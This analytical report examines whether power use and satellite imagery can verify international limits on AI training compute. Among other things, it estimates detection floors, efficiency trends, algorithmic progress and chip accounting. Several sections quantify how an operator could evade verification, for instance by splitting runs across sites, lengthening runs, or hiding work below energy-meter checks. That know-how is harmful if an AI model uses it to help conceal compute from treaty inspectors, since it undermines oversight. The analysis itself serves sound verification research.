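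Inspectors could plausibly visit a thousand or so sites, but they would find no AI chips at most of them. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of the power used by data centres went to computing other than AI, and they doubt that satellite images can distinguish AI data centres from others. If the list went down to sites of 100 kW, it would include tens of thousands of known data centres, not counting any that are still unknown.

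### How firm is the 10 MW floor?

The 10 MW figure depends mostly on a single image classifier, which Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognised every data centre above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). One of the 0.5 MW sites was a small university cluster.

Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many larger sites the sample contained, so the perfect score is hard to interpret. A classifier that misses one large site in eight on average would have a 7% chance of finding them all if there were 20, but almost no chance if there were 100.

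Four misses are also weak evidence. A classifier that finds half of all small sites would miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The sample had no site between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the detection floor could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure relies on a single analysis and that observers might detect smaller sites with more effort.

The floor may also be too optimistic. Recognising a data centre in a given image is much easier than searching a whole country, where false alarms matter as much as misses. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary buildings would produce 10,000 false alarms for every million it examined. Koopmanschap and Barten give no false-alarm rate for Clymer's classifier. The Federation of American Scientists was more pessimistic about searching, even for very large sites.

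A newer test also suggests that recognition is harder than Clymer's results imply. *Infra-Bench CLS* (2026) compared seven AI models for analysing images of the Earth's surface on ten classes of infrastructure. The best model's F1 score for data centres was 0.51, about what a model would score if it found half of the data centres and was right half the time when it reported one. A baseline using random features scored 0.29.

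Substations were even harder to detect, with a best score of about 0.2, which is discouraging for finding data centres through their power connections. A dedicated search could probably do better than these scores, because the test trained only a simple final step on top of unchanged models. The test also gave a single score for all data centres, so it is unclear whether the missed sites were mostly small.

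Grid data don't yet offer a clear solution. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) tested a method for detecting AI loads that rise and fall together, using measurements that grid operators collect. The method detected 52% of the time windows containing such an episode, with a false-alarm rate of 20.8%. Finding an unknown site is a different task, but a similar false-alarm rate would produce too many false leads in a search across thousands of industrial customers.

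The smallest data centre that researchers can find in practice using public sources is probably well above 10 MW. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that some data centres will be too obscure to appear in news, rumours or existing databases. Epoch AI usually needs a lead from one of these sources before it examines images, so it could miss a site that a classifier would have recognised.

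### More computing fits under the same floor

More efficient chips let a site hold more computing while staying under the 10 MW detection floor. They don't change the floor itself, because a 10 MW site gives off the same amount of heat whichever chips it uses. At 1.3 kW of server power per H100-equivalent, 10 MW supports about 7,700 H100-equivalents, and at 0.63 kW it supports about 16,000. Two Nvidia products already in use fall on either side of 0.63 kW. GB200 racks use about 0.7 kW per H100-equivalent, and Vera Rubin racks use about 0.4 kW if Nvidia's speed claims for them are right.

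Koopmanschap and Barten state their detection floor as roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. That figure can be misleading now, because a site with that capacity would need 13 MW with H100s but only about 7 MW with GB200 racks, which is below the power level at which they consider detection reliable. They recognise that hardware progress lets the same computing fit in smaller facilities, but they don't calculate how quickly the required size falls.

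The time until a given amount of computing fits under the floor is

**years = ln(power needed now ÷ detection floor) ÷ ln(yearly gain in performance per watt)**

Servers for 100,000 H100s need 130 MW, 13 times the 10 MW floor. If performance per watt improves by a factor of 1.26 a year, the same computing fits in 10 MW after about 11 years. At 1.4 a year it takes 7.6 years, and at 1.6 it takes 5.5. The highest rate probably describes performance per chip rather than per watt, so the best estimate uses a rate of about 1.3, which gives close to ten years. The table gives the years for other site sizes.

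| Power needed now | 1.26× a year | 1.3× a year | 1.4× a year | 1.6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 MW | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 50 MW | 7.0 | 6.1 | 4.8 | 3.4 |
| 130 MW | 11 | 9.8 | 7.6 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 MW | 20 | 18 | 14 | 9.8 |

For the 130 MW site, much of this time has already passed, because the H100 came out in 2022. According to Nvidia's figures, Vera Rubin racks could provide the same computing with about 38 MW. If efficiency then improves by 30% a year, the site's computing would need only 10 MW after another five years, in the early 2030s. Counting ten years from 2022 gives about the same date.

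These figures cover only the servers' power. If the 10 MW floor applies to the whole facility's power, including cooling, the site would stay detectable for one to two years longer.

An error in the detection floor changes the date when a site becomes undetectable by less than one might expect. Suppose chip efficiency improves by 30% a year. If the true floor is 3.2 MW, the 130 MW site stays detectable for about four years longer. If the true floor is 30 MW, the site becomes undetectable about four years sooner.

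Better detection would therefore keep a site detectable for longer, but observers would have to keep improving it. To keep a fixed amount of computing capacity detectable, they would have to lower the minimum detectable site power by 23% a year, from 10 MW to 2.7 MW over five years. A 2.7 MW site is too small for the cooling towers that make a 10 MW site unusual.

The list of known data centres to check would also grow. Pilz and Heim's ranges suggest there were about 670 data centres above 10 MW and about 17,000 above 0.1 MW, taking the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale. If the number rises smoothly between those sizes, inspectors covering a fixed computing capacity would have to consider about 20% more data centres each year, even if no new ones were built. After five years, the list would grow from about 670 to about 1,700.

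### How much power does a run of 10²⁶ FLOP need?

The same calculation works for a training run, but it also requires the run's length and utilisation. Take a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which lasts 90 days in 8-bit format at 40% utilisation. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so:

- average speed = 10²⁶ ÷ (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s
- peak speed = average speed ÷ 0.4 ≈ 3.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s
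- capacity = peak speed ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 16,200 H100-equivalents

The servers for this run need about 21 MW with H100s, roughly twice the 10 MW detection floor. They need about 12 MW with GB200 racks, and 10 MW at 0.63 kW per H100-equivalent. With Vera Rubin racks, they would need about 6 MW, according to Nvidia's figures. So if the floor is 10 MW, a site just large enough for this run was comfortably detectable with the chips of 2022 but may not be with those of 2026.

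Other assumptions would shift these numbers a lot. Training the same model in 16-bit format would double the power, as would finishing in 45 days. At 30% utilisation the H100 servers would need 28 MW. A threshold in FLOP therefore doesn't correspond to any single site size, and an agreement that relied on size would have to specify the longest training run it covers.

Whether a smaller site matters also depends on how developers use it. Scher and Thiergart describe a run that needs 100,000 H100s, spread over 20 data centres with 5,000 each. Each site would need about 6 MW, roughly what 5,500 American homes use, and they consider this too little for power use to be a useful way to detect it. If an agreement had to cover such sites, they would have been below the 10 MW floor from the start.

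### Which thresholds were ever visible by power?

Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared set compute thresholds, and three of those include a limit on computing capacity. *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would require a licence for facilities above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and ban those above 10¹⁹. *Keep the Future Human* (2025), by Anthony Aguirre, sets both levels ten times higher. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would monitor any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s.

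The table converts these limits to server power, assuming that they refer to peak 8-bit speed.

| Capacity threshold | What applies above it | Power on H100s | Power on Vera Rubin racks | Above the 10 MW floor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | monitoring | 21 kW | 6 kW | never |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | licence | 66 kW | 19 kW | never |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | licence | 660 kW | 190 kW | never |
| 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | ban | 6.6 MW | 1.9 MW | only in 16-bit format |
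| 10²⁰ FLOP/s | ban | 66 MW | 19 MW | yes, until about 2029 |

Power monitoring could never have enforced the three lowest thresholds, whatever happened to chip efficiency. Even with A100s from 2020, the chips needed for 10¹⁸ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision would have drawn only 1.3 MW. Sixteen H100s fill two standard servers and use about as much electricity as 20 American homes. Observers could detect them by their power use only if the detection floor were nearly 500 times lower than the current estimate.

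How long a site with 10¹⁹ FLOP/s stays detectable depends on the number format used to count its capacity. At 16 bits, that capacity would have needed about 13 MW with H100s but only about 7 MW with GB200 racks, so one generation of chips could have taken the site from above the detection floor to below it. An agreement that sets a limit in FLOP/s therefore has to specify the format.

A site with 10²⁰ FLOP/s would still be detectable with today's chips, but if Nvidia's claims are right, it would draw only about twice the 10 MW needed for detection. If efficiency improves by 30% a year, the site's power use would fall below 10 MW after another two and a half years. This is the only capacity threshold for which future efficiency gains determine whether power monitoring works.

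The same proposals set limits on total training compute that range from 10²² to 10²⁷ FLOP. Under the assumptions above, a 90-day run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs only about 2 MW on H100s, so monitoring power use would not detect a site just large enough for it. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP needs about 210 MW on H100s and 60 MW on Vera Rubin racks. If efficiency improves by 30% a year, the 60 MW would take nearly seven years to fall to 10 MW.

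The low thresholds may still be reasonable. Under the draft treaty, satellites would look for large undeclared sites, while each country's own authorities would rely mainly on more precise methods, which could include records of chip purchases. But with a 16-chip threshold, satellite images that show no suspicious buildings are almost no evidence of compliance.

### Could governments detect smaller sites?

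Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find data centres that independent researchers can't. Nuclear agreements offer a precedent. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), international inspectors looking for undeclared facilities combine their own limited information with tips that national intelligence agencies volunteer.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists national intelligence as one of six largely independent ways to verify compliance and treats satellite images as a less robust supplement. Its framework covers the use of thousands of AI chips for several months. That could mean only a few megawatts of H100s, so the framework would have to work below the 10 MW floor. The paper also describes the effectiveness of intelligence work as unclear, and nobody outside the agencies can quantify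 it.

Better sensors would help, but their readings would still depend on a site's power use. Scher and Thiergart suggest infrared images, since a data centre that runs constantly may stay within a narrow temperature range all day. For the same computing capacity, more efficient chips give off less heat and need less cooling equipment, so there is less of both to detect.

Information from people depends much less on a site's power use. Small data centres employ fewer people and attract less attention, so Koopmanschap and Barten expect fewer leads about them. But more efficient chips don't reduce the number of researchers a frontier project needs. Scher and Thiergart estimate that only hundreds to thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI development, chip design or chip manufacturing. A researcher could expose an illegal project even if its data centre looked like a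 supermarket.

All of these estimates assume nobody is trying to hide the site, and concealment would lower confidence even for sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

### Hidden chips don't become more efficient

The ten-year estimate for a 130 MW site assumes that its owner can obtain more efficient chips to replace the current ones. A site that keeps the same 100,000 H100s will still need 130 MW of server power at full load in ten years, as it does today.

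Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if every chip made after an agreement went to a monitored site, observers would have to search for hidden capacity only once, when the agreement began. Later, more efficient chips would never reach the hidden sites, so the amount of computing that could fit below the detection floor would stop growing.

The computing capacity that fits in a 10 MW site would stop growing at a level set by the best chips sold before the controls took effect. That level is about 7,700 H100-equivalents with H100s and about 26,000 with Vera Rubin racks. Another five years without controls, with growth of 30% a year, would raise it nearly fourfold. New chips also reach the market quickly. At the rate Nvidia had reached by December 2026, one month's output of Vera Rubin racks could fill more than 20 sites of 10 MW. An agreement would therefore need good records of chips sold before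 it began as well as those sold afterwards.

A hidden site could become a problem later, even if the parties control new chips perfectly. As training methods improve, developers need less computing for the same capability, so the parties may have to lower their limit. Suppose the limit is 10,000 H100-equivalents and an undeclared 10 MW site holds 7,700 H100s. If the parties cut the limit to 5,000, the site violates the agreement with the same chips and power supply, and inspectors may have no record that it exists.

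## How do chip gains compare with other causes that weaken the measures?

More efficient chips are the main threat to an agreement that caps computing at a fixed amount. They matter less to an agreement that tries to keep a particular AI capability out of reach, because better training methods reduce the computing needed for that capability much faster than chips improve. By most estimates, chips account for less than a quarter of the yearly fall in the power needed for a given capability.

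Better chips raise performance per watt, whereas better training methods, known as algorithmic progress, lower the training compute that a capability needs. A site with 10²⁰ FLOP/s needs the same chips and power whatever methods its operator uses, so algorithmic progress doesn't make it harder to detect. But governments would set a limit at that level because of what developers could train above it, and this changes every year as methods improve. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect that the parties will have to lower the limit over time.

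*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, describes how small clusters that nobody monitors could eventually be enough to train a dangerous model. If a single consumer GPU were enough, limits on computing would probably stop working altogether. If the compute needed fell by a factor of 3 every year, a run that needs 100,000 H100s today would need only one after about ten and a half years. Nobody knows whether progress could continue that far.

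Algorithmic progress also helps hidden sites that chip controls have cut off from new hardware, because the operator needs only new code and data. If training efficiency improves by a factor of 3 each year, then after two years a hidden site with 7,700 H100s could do training that used to take about 69,000.

### How fast do training methods improve?

The most familiar estimate, from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and other researchers, is that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 a year. Scher and Thiergart used it to calculate that a model needing 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024. The estimate is based on data from 2012 to 2023 and covers only pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Developers have since made large gains in post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions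 and reason through problems.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists two other estimates of the rate that are close to 3: about 4 from Dario Amodei in 2025 and about 3 from a study of AI prices. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Amodei was guessing and the price study measured the cost of running models, not training them.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got a central estimate of 6. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale, then assumed that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

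**capability = k × ln(training compute) + b**

Here *k* is the gain in capability from extra compute, and *b* is the quality of the training methods. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of

**exp(Δb ÷ k)**

Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. With an average *k* of 0.168, that gives exp(1.77), or about 6.

The estimate of *k* is based on only twelve models, four from each of three generations of Meta's Llama. Small changes in *k* have large effects because it is part of an exponent. The Llama 2 models imply a factor of 4 a year and the Llama 3.1 models a factor of 20. The full range is 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. When they tracked the models with the best training methods at each date, instead of the most capable models, the central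 estimate rose to 9.

The highest estimates come from Aaron Scher, who had used the factor of 3 in his report with Thiergart. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he studied models from 2023 to 2025 and included gains from post-training. For each of about a dozen capability levels, he tracked the least compute any developer had used to reach it and measured how fast that minimum fell. The median fall was a factor of 16 a year, and an average weighted by his own judgement of the data was about 60. Results for individual levels ranged from 2 to about 30,000, which suggests that the method is unreliable. Scher's overall estimate is 20, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

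Scher measured how much less computing power later developers need to reproduce a capability that someone else has already reached. This reduction can be much larger than the one leaders get from better methods, because followers can copy techniques and learn from the leaders' models. It is also more relevant to a hidden site, where the concern is how soon a small operator could do what a large one has done.

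As a check, Scher compared two of Alibaba's Qwen models released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one did better on tests with roughly a tenth of the training compute, which is equivalent to about a 40-fold reduction a year. However, it wrote much longer answers and cost more to run, so some of the computing had moved from training to use.

One critic of Scher's analysis argued that developers may have tuned newer models to the tests and that test questions may have leaked into the training data. The critic still forecast a 13-fold reduction over the following year at one capability level, but expected this figure to exaggerate the real gain. So a factor of 3 looks too low for catching up, even allowing for the critic's doubts.

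Ho has also raised his estimate well above his original figure. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter article giving his personal view, his best guess is a factor of 10 a year for all stages of training, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy".

### Chips against training methods

At 1.4 times a year, a slightly generous rate, chip gains alone would take 7.6 years to bring the 130 MW for 100,000 H100s down to the 10 MW detection floor. If training methods also improve by a factor of 3 a year, the power needed for the same capability falls by a factor of 1.4 × 3 = 4.2 a year, and the time becomes

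**ln(130 ÷ 10) ÷ ln(4.2) ≈ 1.8 years**

The two factors multiply, so their shares have to be compared on a logarithmic scale. Chips contribute ln(1.4) ÷ ln(4.2), or 23%, of the combined gain. One year of better methods saves as much power as a little over three years of better chips.

The table repeats the calculation for the other estimates, always with chips improving by 1.4 times a year.

| Fall in compute needed per year | Source of the estimate | Chips' share of the combined gain | Time from 130 MW to 10 MW |
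|---|---|---|---|
| none | chips alone | 100% | 7.6 years |
| 2× | low end of Ho's personal range | 33% | 2.5 years |
| 3× | 2024 paper, pre-training only | 23% | 1.8 years |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 16% | 1.2 years |
| 10× | Ho's personal best guess | 13% | 1 year |
| 16× | Scher, median | 11% | 10 months |
| 60× | Scher, weighted average | 8% | 7 months |

If chips improve by 1.3 times a year, the time in the first row becomes 9.8 years, but no other time in the table increases by more than about ten weeks. Uncertainty about chips therefore hardly matters for a fixed capability, though it matters a great deal for a fixed amount of computing.

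More efficient chips would weaken the measures as much as better training methods do only if methods improved by 1.4 times a year. That rate falls in the lowest part of Ho and colleagues' range, and all the central estimates are much higher.

To keep covering the same capability at these rates, an agreement would have to lower a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP to about 10²⁵ after two years at a factor of 3 a year, or to 10²⁴ at a factor of 10. Even at the lower rate, a 90-day run at the new limit would be well below the detection floor, without any improvement in chips.

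### Would a small hidden site get the same gains?

The higher estimates probably exaggerate what a hidden site could gain if an agreement had stopped frontier training elsewhere. A factor of 10 a year would compound to a factor of nearly a million over the almost six years between OpenAI's GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Ho doubts that changes in the algorithms alone could explain so large a gain, because the two models are fairly similar in design. He thinks much of the gain came from better training data, including text written by other AI models.

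Developers can also train a small model to imitate a larger one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. But that 3% doesn't include the compute used to train the larger model in the first place. The operator of a hidden site would need access to a stronger model to save compute this way. If an agreement stopped developers from training stronger models, or stopped outsiders from accessing them, catching up would take longer.

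Some improvements also work better in large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) suggests that most of the measured gains may come from growth in computing rather than from new inventions. It compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. According to Epoch AI's account, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute for the same result at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ FLOP and adding later improvements gives a total gain of over 20,000-fold, or 2.23 times a year.

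If that is right, someone training with little compute gets a smaller saving than the leaders do, and progress would slow if everyone stopped increasing the size of their training runs. The evidence is thin, though, because the experiments went no higher than 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the result at 10²³ is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude.

Algorithmic progress could also speed up. Scher and Thiergart point out that it comes mostly from ordinary research and engineering, which AI systems may learn to do relatively early. Ho thinks a shortage of computing power would probably limit the acceleration, but he is far from certain.

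If frontier training has stopped, it therefore seems more defensible to assume that training methods improve by a factor of 2 or 3 a year than by 16 or 60. The higher rates better fit today's conditions, in which leading developers are still advancing and some publish their models. Even at a factor of 2, training methods would account for two-thirds of the combined gain from methods and chips.

### Leaders go further while others catch up

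The largest sites remain important even as requirements fall. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of getting more capability from each dollar of computing. The access effect lets more people reach a given capability, because it costs less. The performance effect lets everyone reach a higher capability for the same money. The distinction is adapted from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020), which applied it to the amount of data a system needs.

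The access effect can be large. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. But the companies that spend the most use the same improvements to build more capable systems. In Pilz, Heim and Brown's model, a large company reaches a new capability first, followed by a smaller company and then an individual, and by then the large company is far ahead of both. Leading companies can widen the gap by spending more or keeping their best methods secret.

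This supports watching the largest sites, because the most dangerous new capabilities will probably appear there first. How much warning that gives depends on how quickly a small site can follow. Suppose a developer used all 1,246 MW of Colossus 2 for one run. A 10 MW site has about 125 times less power. If it had access to new chips and ran for the same length of time, it could reach the same capability after

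**ln(125) ÷ ln(4.2) ≈ 3.4 years**

The delay is 1.8 years if methods improve by a factor of 10 a year, and about the same at the slower rate if the original run used only a tenth of Colossus 2. There may be no delay if the leader publishes its model or someone steals it, since others can then run it without training their own.

Pilz, Heim and Brown want governments to use this delay to prepare defences, perhaps with the leaders' stronger models. In cybersecurity, for example, a stronger model could find and fix weaknesses before a weaker one exploits them. They are less optimistic about biology, where an attack may be much easier to carry out than to stop. Their case for concentrating on large sites is therefore weakest when the leaders' advantage doesn't protect everyone else and one small group could do great harm with a capability the leaders reached years ago.

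A pause in frontier development would stop the leaders from moving ahead, but the access effect would continue as long as training methods or available chips kept improving. As the pause went on, more sites could reach the prohibited capability, and monitoring only the largest sites would miss more of them.

Even at the frontier, differences in methods limit how much can be inferred from a site's size. If methods improve by a factor of 3 a year, a company one year ahead of its rival could get as much from 400 MW as the rival gets from 1,200 MW with the same chips. Pilz, Heim and Brown note that leading developers have become reluctant to publish their methods, so outsiders can't easily correct for this.

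### Longer runs

A developer can also use less power by taking more time. The run of 10²⁶ FLOP that needs about 12 MW over 90 days with GB200 racks would need only about 4 MW over 270 days.

According to Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training*, run length has historically grown by 26% to 50% a year. Longer runs therefore reduced the power needed for a given amount of training about as fast as better chips did, or faster. Many runs now last more than 100 days, and Epoch AI expects growth to slow to 10% to 20% a year. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* assumed that runs could last two to nine months. Lengthening runs from three months to nine would save as much power as about four years of chip gains at 30% a year, but a developer can do that only once.

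If a developer can't switch to better chips or methods during a run, the run length that reaches a given capability soonest is

**1 ÷ ln(yearly gain)**

If chips and methods together improve by a factor of 4.2 a year, the longest training run worth doing is about eight months. For a hidden site that can't get new chips but whose methods improve by a factor of 3 a year, it is about eleven months. An agreement would therefore need to account for runs of up to about a year, but an operator in a hurry would have little reason to train for much longer unless progress slowed.

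### Training across several sites

Developers can also spread a run over several data centres. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* outlined a 10 GW run across a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometres. The sites would average more than 800 MW each, so none of them would be hard to see. Epoch AI expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts before they train this way.

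There are early signs, however, that developers are spreading training runs across data centres. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini model across more than one data centre. It also quotes Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, as saying that Microsoft had signed deals worth over $10 billion with fibre companies to connect its data centres. Anyone using site power to set an upper limit on the largest possible run would have to add up the power of all the sites a developer can link.

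Splitting a run among sites matters more for a threshold. An operator who divided 130 MW of servers among 13 sites would bring each one down to 10 MW immediately. But searchers would then have 13 chances to find a site. If each site had a 30% chance of discovery, independent of the others, the chance of finding at least one would be 99%, and at 5% each it would be 49%. Splitting therefore protects an operator only if each site is very hard to find.

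Training over the ordinary internet would scatter the chips much further. This is harder because a typical home connection uploads only about 60 megabits per second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* finds that such training is growing about 20-fold a year but is unlikely to reach frontier amounts of compute this decade. It could reach a threshold far below the frontier sooner.

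### Power that serves users

Data centres also run finished models for customers, and the buildings and cooling look the same from outside whether a site is training models or serving users. If 80% of a 1,000 MW site serves users, only 200 MW is available for training, and an observer who assumed the whole site was training would overestimate the training compute by a factor of five.

This error makes a developer's training look larger than it is, whereas better chips and methods make an old estimate too low. It can also hide real growth in training. If the operator stopped serving and used the whole site for training, training capacity would rise fivefold with the same chips, but total power use might barely change. Chip gains of 30% a year would take about six years to add as much capacity.

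If an agreement covers only training, an inspector would have to check that chips declared for serving users are not switched to training, or count them as potential training capacity. The computing used to serve users can also matter in itself. Pilz, Heim and Brown point out that it determines how many copies of a model a developer can run at once, and therefore how widely a dangerous model could operate.

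## Can the measures be corrected or supplemented?

Governments can keep a power-based rule up to date by lowering its trigger, the power level above which a site has to report or accept inspection. A 100 MW trigger can be lowered for seven to nine years before it falls below the 10 MW detection floor. Records of the chips solve more of the problem, but collecting them requires access to chip factories and data centres, which takes far more cooperation than photographing buildings from above.

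### Lowering the trigger every year

If performance per watt improves by a factor of *g* a year, the trigger that covers the same computing after *t* years is

**new trigger = old trigger ÷ gᵗ**

| Years since the rule began | Trigger at 1.3× a year | Trigger at 1.4× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 MW | 100 MW |
| 1 | 77 MW | 71 MW |
| 2 | 59 MW | 51 MW |
| 3 | 46 MW | 36 MW |
| 5 | 27 MW | 19 MW |
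| 10 | 7 MW | 3.5 MW |

Assuming too high a rate of improvement is the safer mistake. If a government assumes that chips become 1.4 times as efficient each year and the true figure is 1.3, after three years some sites will have to report with 20% less computing than the rule intended. If it assumes 1.3 and the true figure is 1.4, sites with up to 25% more computing than the intended limit will escape reporting.

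Drafters could avoid guessing a growth rate by using a published efficiency figure for the chips on sale, but they would still have to choose which chip. Suppose they based the 100 MW trigger on H100s, which corresponds to about 67,500 H100-equivalents. To cover the same computing on Vera Rubin racks, they would have to lower the trigger to about 29 MW, if Nvidia's speed claims are right. A 30 MW site that still used H100s would then have to report, even though it had less than a third of the computing the rule was meant to cover. Using the average chip in service would exempt many older sites but miss new ones with computing just above the intended limit, so the newest chip is the better choice for enforcing a threshold.

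The rule would also need an agreed number format. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) lists peak speeds for a single A100 ranging from 19.5 trillion operations per second with 32-bit numbers to 624 trillion with 8-bit integers. An operator and a regulator who used different formats could disagree by a factor of 32 about the same chip's peak speed.

The effect of a power trigger also depends on whether it refers to rated or metered power. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites tests in which H100 servers peaked at 8.4 kW, 18% below the manufacturer's rating of 10.2 kW. Servers rated at 120 MW in total could therefore stay below a trigger of 100 MW of metered power, a gap equivalent to about eight months of chip progress.

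Regular reviews limit how much extra computing an operator can fit below the trigger as chips improve. If chip efficiency rises by 30% a year and the government reviews the trigger every two years, an operator could fit 1.7 times the intended computing below it just before each review.

No index handles large differences in chip efficiency between countries well. 67,500 H100-equivalents need about 142 MW with chips like those at Huawei's Horinger site, but only 49 MW with the Google chips at Lake Mariner. A worldwide trigger of 49 MW would make operators with Huawei's chips report at about a third of the intended computing capacity, and their government would probably object. Separate triggers of 49 MW and 142 MW would be fairer in principle, but an operator under the higher one who obtained the more efficient chips could run nearly 200,000 H100-equivalents without reporting.

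Each cut to the threshold also brings in more data centres that do no AI work. Scher and Thiergart discuss a rule under which a country would disclose every data centre above about 5 MW. Some of those sites might run classified government networks, and the government would be reluctant to admit foreign inspectors to them. The inspectors would be there only to find out whether a site had AI chips and what the chips were doing, so Scher and Thiergart suggest that monitoring the chips from the start may be easier.

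A power trigger needs this correction only if it is meant to cover computing. A rule that protects the electricity grid can keep the same megawatt threshold indefinitely, because a 100 MW load strains the grid equally whichever chips use it. The American air-quality permits that help analysts estimate a site's power exist to control pollution from generators, which doesn't depend on the chips either. Such rules produce useful data for AI monitoring as a side effect.

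One American reporting rule for AI set its threshold in computing operations rather than watts. Executive Order 14110, in force from October 2023 to January 2025, required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, according to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026). More efficient chips don't change a threshold in operations, but the government depended on developers to count and report their own operations.

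### Following the chips

Disclosing a site's chips supplies the missing performance per watt, which removes the largest source of error in estimating computing from power.

An operator that filled a site with Vera Rubin racks but declared H100s would hide more than two-thirds of the site's computing capacity. Electricity readings would not reveal this, because a 100 MW site draws the same power with either chip. Inspectors would have to look inside some of the racks or compare the declaration with sales records to catch it.

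Chip accounting uses such records to follow each chip from the factory to a data centre. It is practical because few companies can make advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the lithography machines. Under the system they describe, monitors would follow every new chip through testing, packaging and installation, and would by default refuse transfers to unmonitored sites. A factory whose output couldn't be tracked would have to stop production.

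Chips sold before the agreement are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips, counted as H100-equivalents, to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million are in China and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that further work could trace much of this remainder and leave about a million unaccounted for.

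Even a million H100 equivalents is about the capacity of Stargate Abilene, or enough H100s for nearly 150 hidden sites with 10 MW of IT power each. Knowing who owns the chips also doesn't reveal where they are. Epoch AI has located less than half of the world's AI computing capacity.

To locate existing chips, Scher and Thiergart would have countries declare them. Inspectors would then count the chips and install cameras to check that they aren't moved. Future chips could answer signals from servers around the world, and the response times would show roughly where each chip is. Each chip would sign its answers with a secret key, but anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

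More efficient chips weaken accounting much less than they weaken satellite searches, because a register records the chip type. But the register must weight chips by performance. The draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s is equivalent to seven B200s, or to only two Rubin GPUs if Nvidia's claims are right. As chips get faster, a smuggler needs to steal fewer, and a small error in the count conceals more computing.

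### What a meter can show at a declared site

An inspector who knows a site's chips can compare its electricity use with the work the operator claims to have done. Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much extra work a dishonest operator could do without arousing suspicion, assuming that the meter is accurate and the declared work really ran. The energy available for hidden work sets one limit:

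**hidden operations ≤ (uncertainty in energy for declared work + uncertainty in overhead energy) ÷ energy per hidden operation**

In tests on A100s, a 16-bit operation used between 1.1 and 2.2 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending partly on the numbers involved. An operator can therefore run the declared work on data that need little energy, claim that it needed a lot, and use the difference for hidden work. A hidden 8-bit operation can use as little as 0.5 picojoules. Time also limits the hidden work, which has to run while the chip isn't busy with declared work.

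The table shows the most computation an operator could hide, as a percentage of what the chip could do at full speed in the declared 16-bit format. Each row includes the checks and assumptions of the rows above it.

| What the inspector checks or assumes | Most that the operator could hide |
|---|---|
| Reads the meter and confirms the declared number format | 116% |
| Reruns the declared work to measure its energy use | 34% |
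| Assumes that the hidden work resembles two measured AI workloads | 7.1% |
| Assumes that the chip stayed warm throughout | 5.9% |

The top figure can exceed 100% because the A100's peak speed doubles with 8-bit numbers. That figure is a theoretical worst case, but Kimpson and colleagues also hid 41% in practice, so a meter alone is a weak check.

The lower rows depend on conditions that inspectors can't yet meet. Rerunning the work helps only if the inspector knows what clock speed the operator's chips ran at, and no deployable method can establish that. Without that information, the limit stays at about 100%. The experiments also used one model of chip and its built-in energy readings, not an external meter on a whole data centre.

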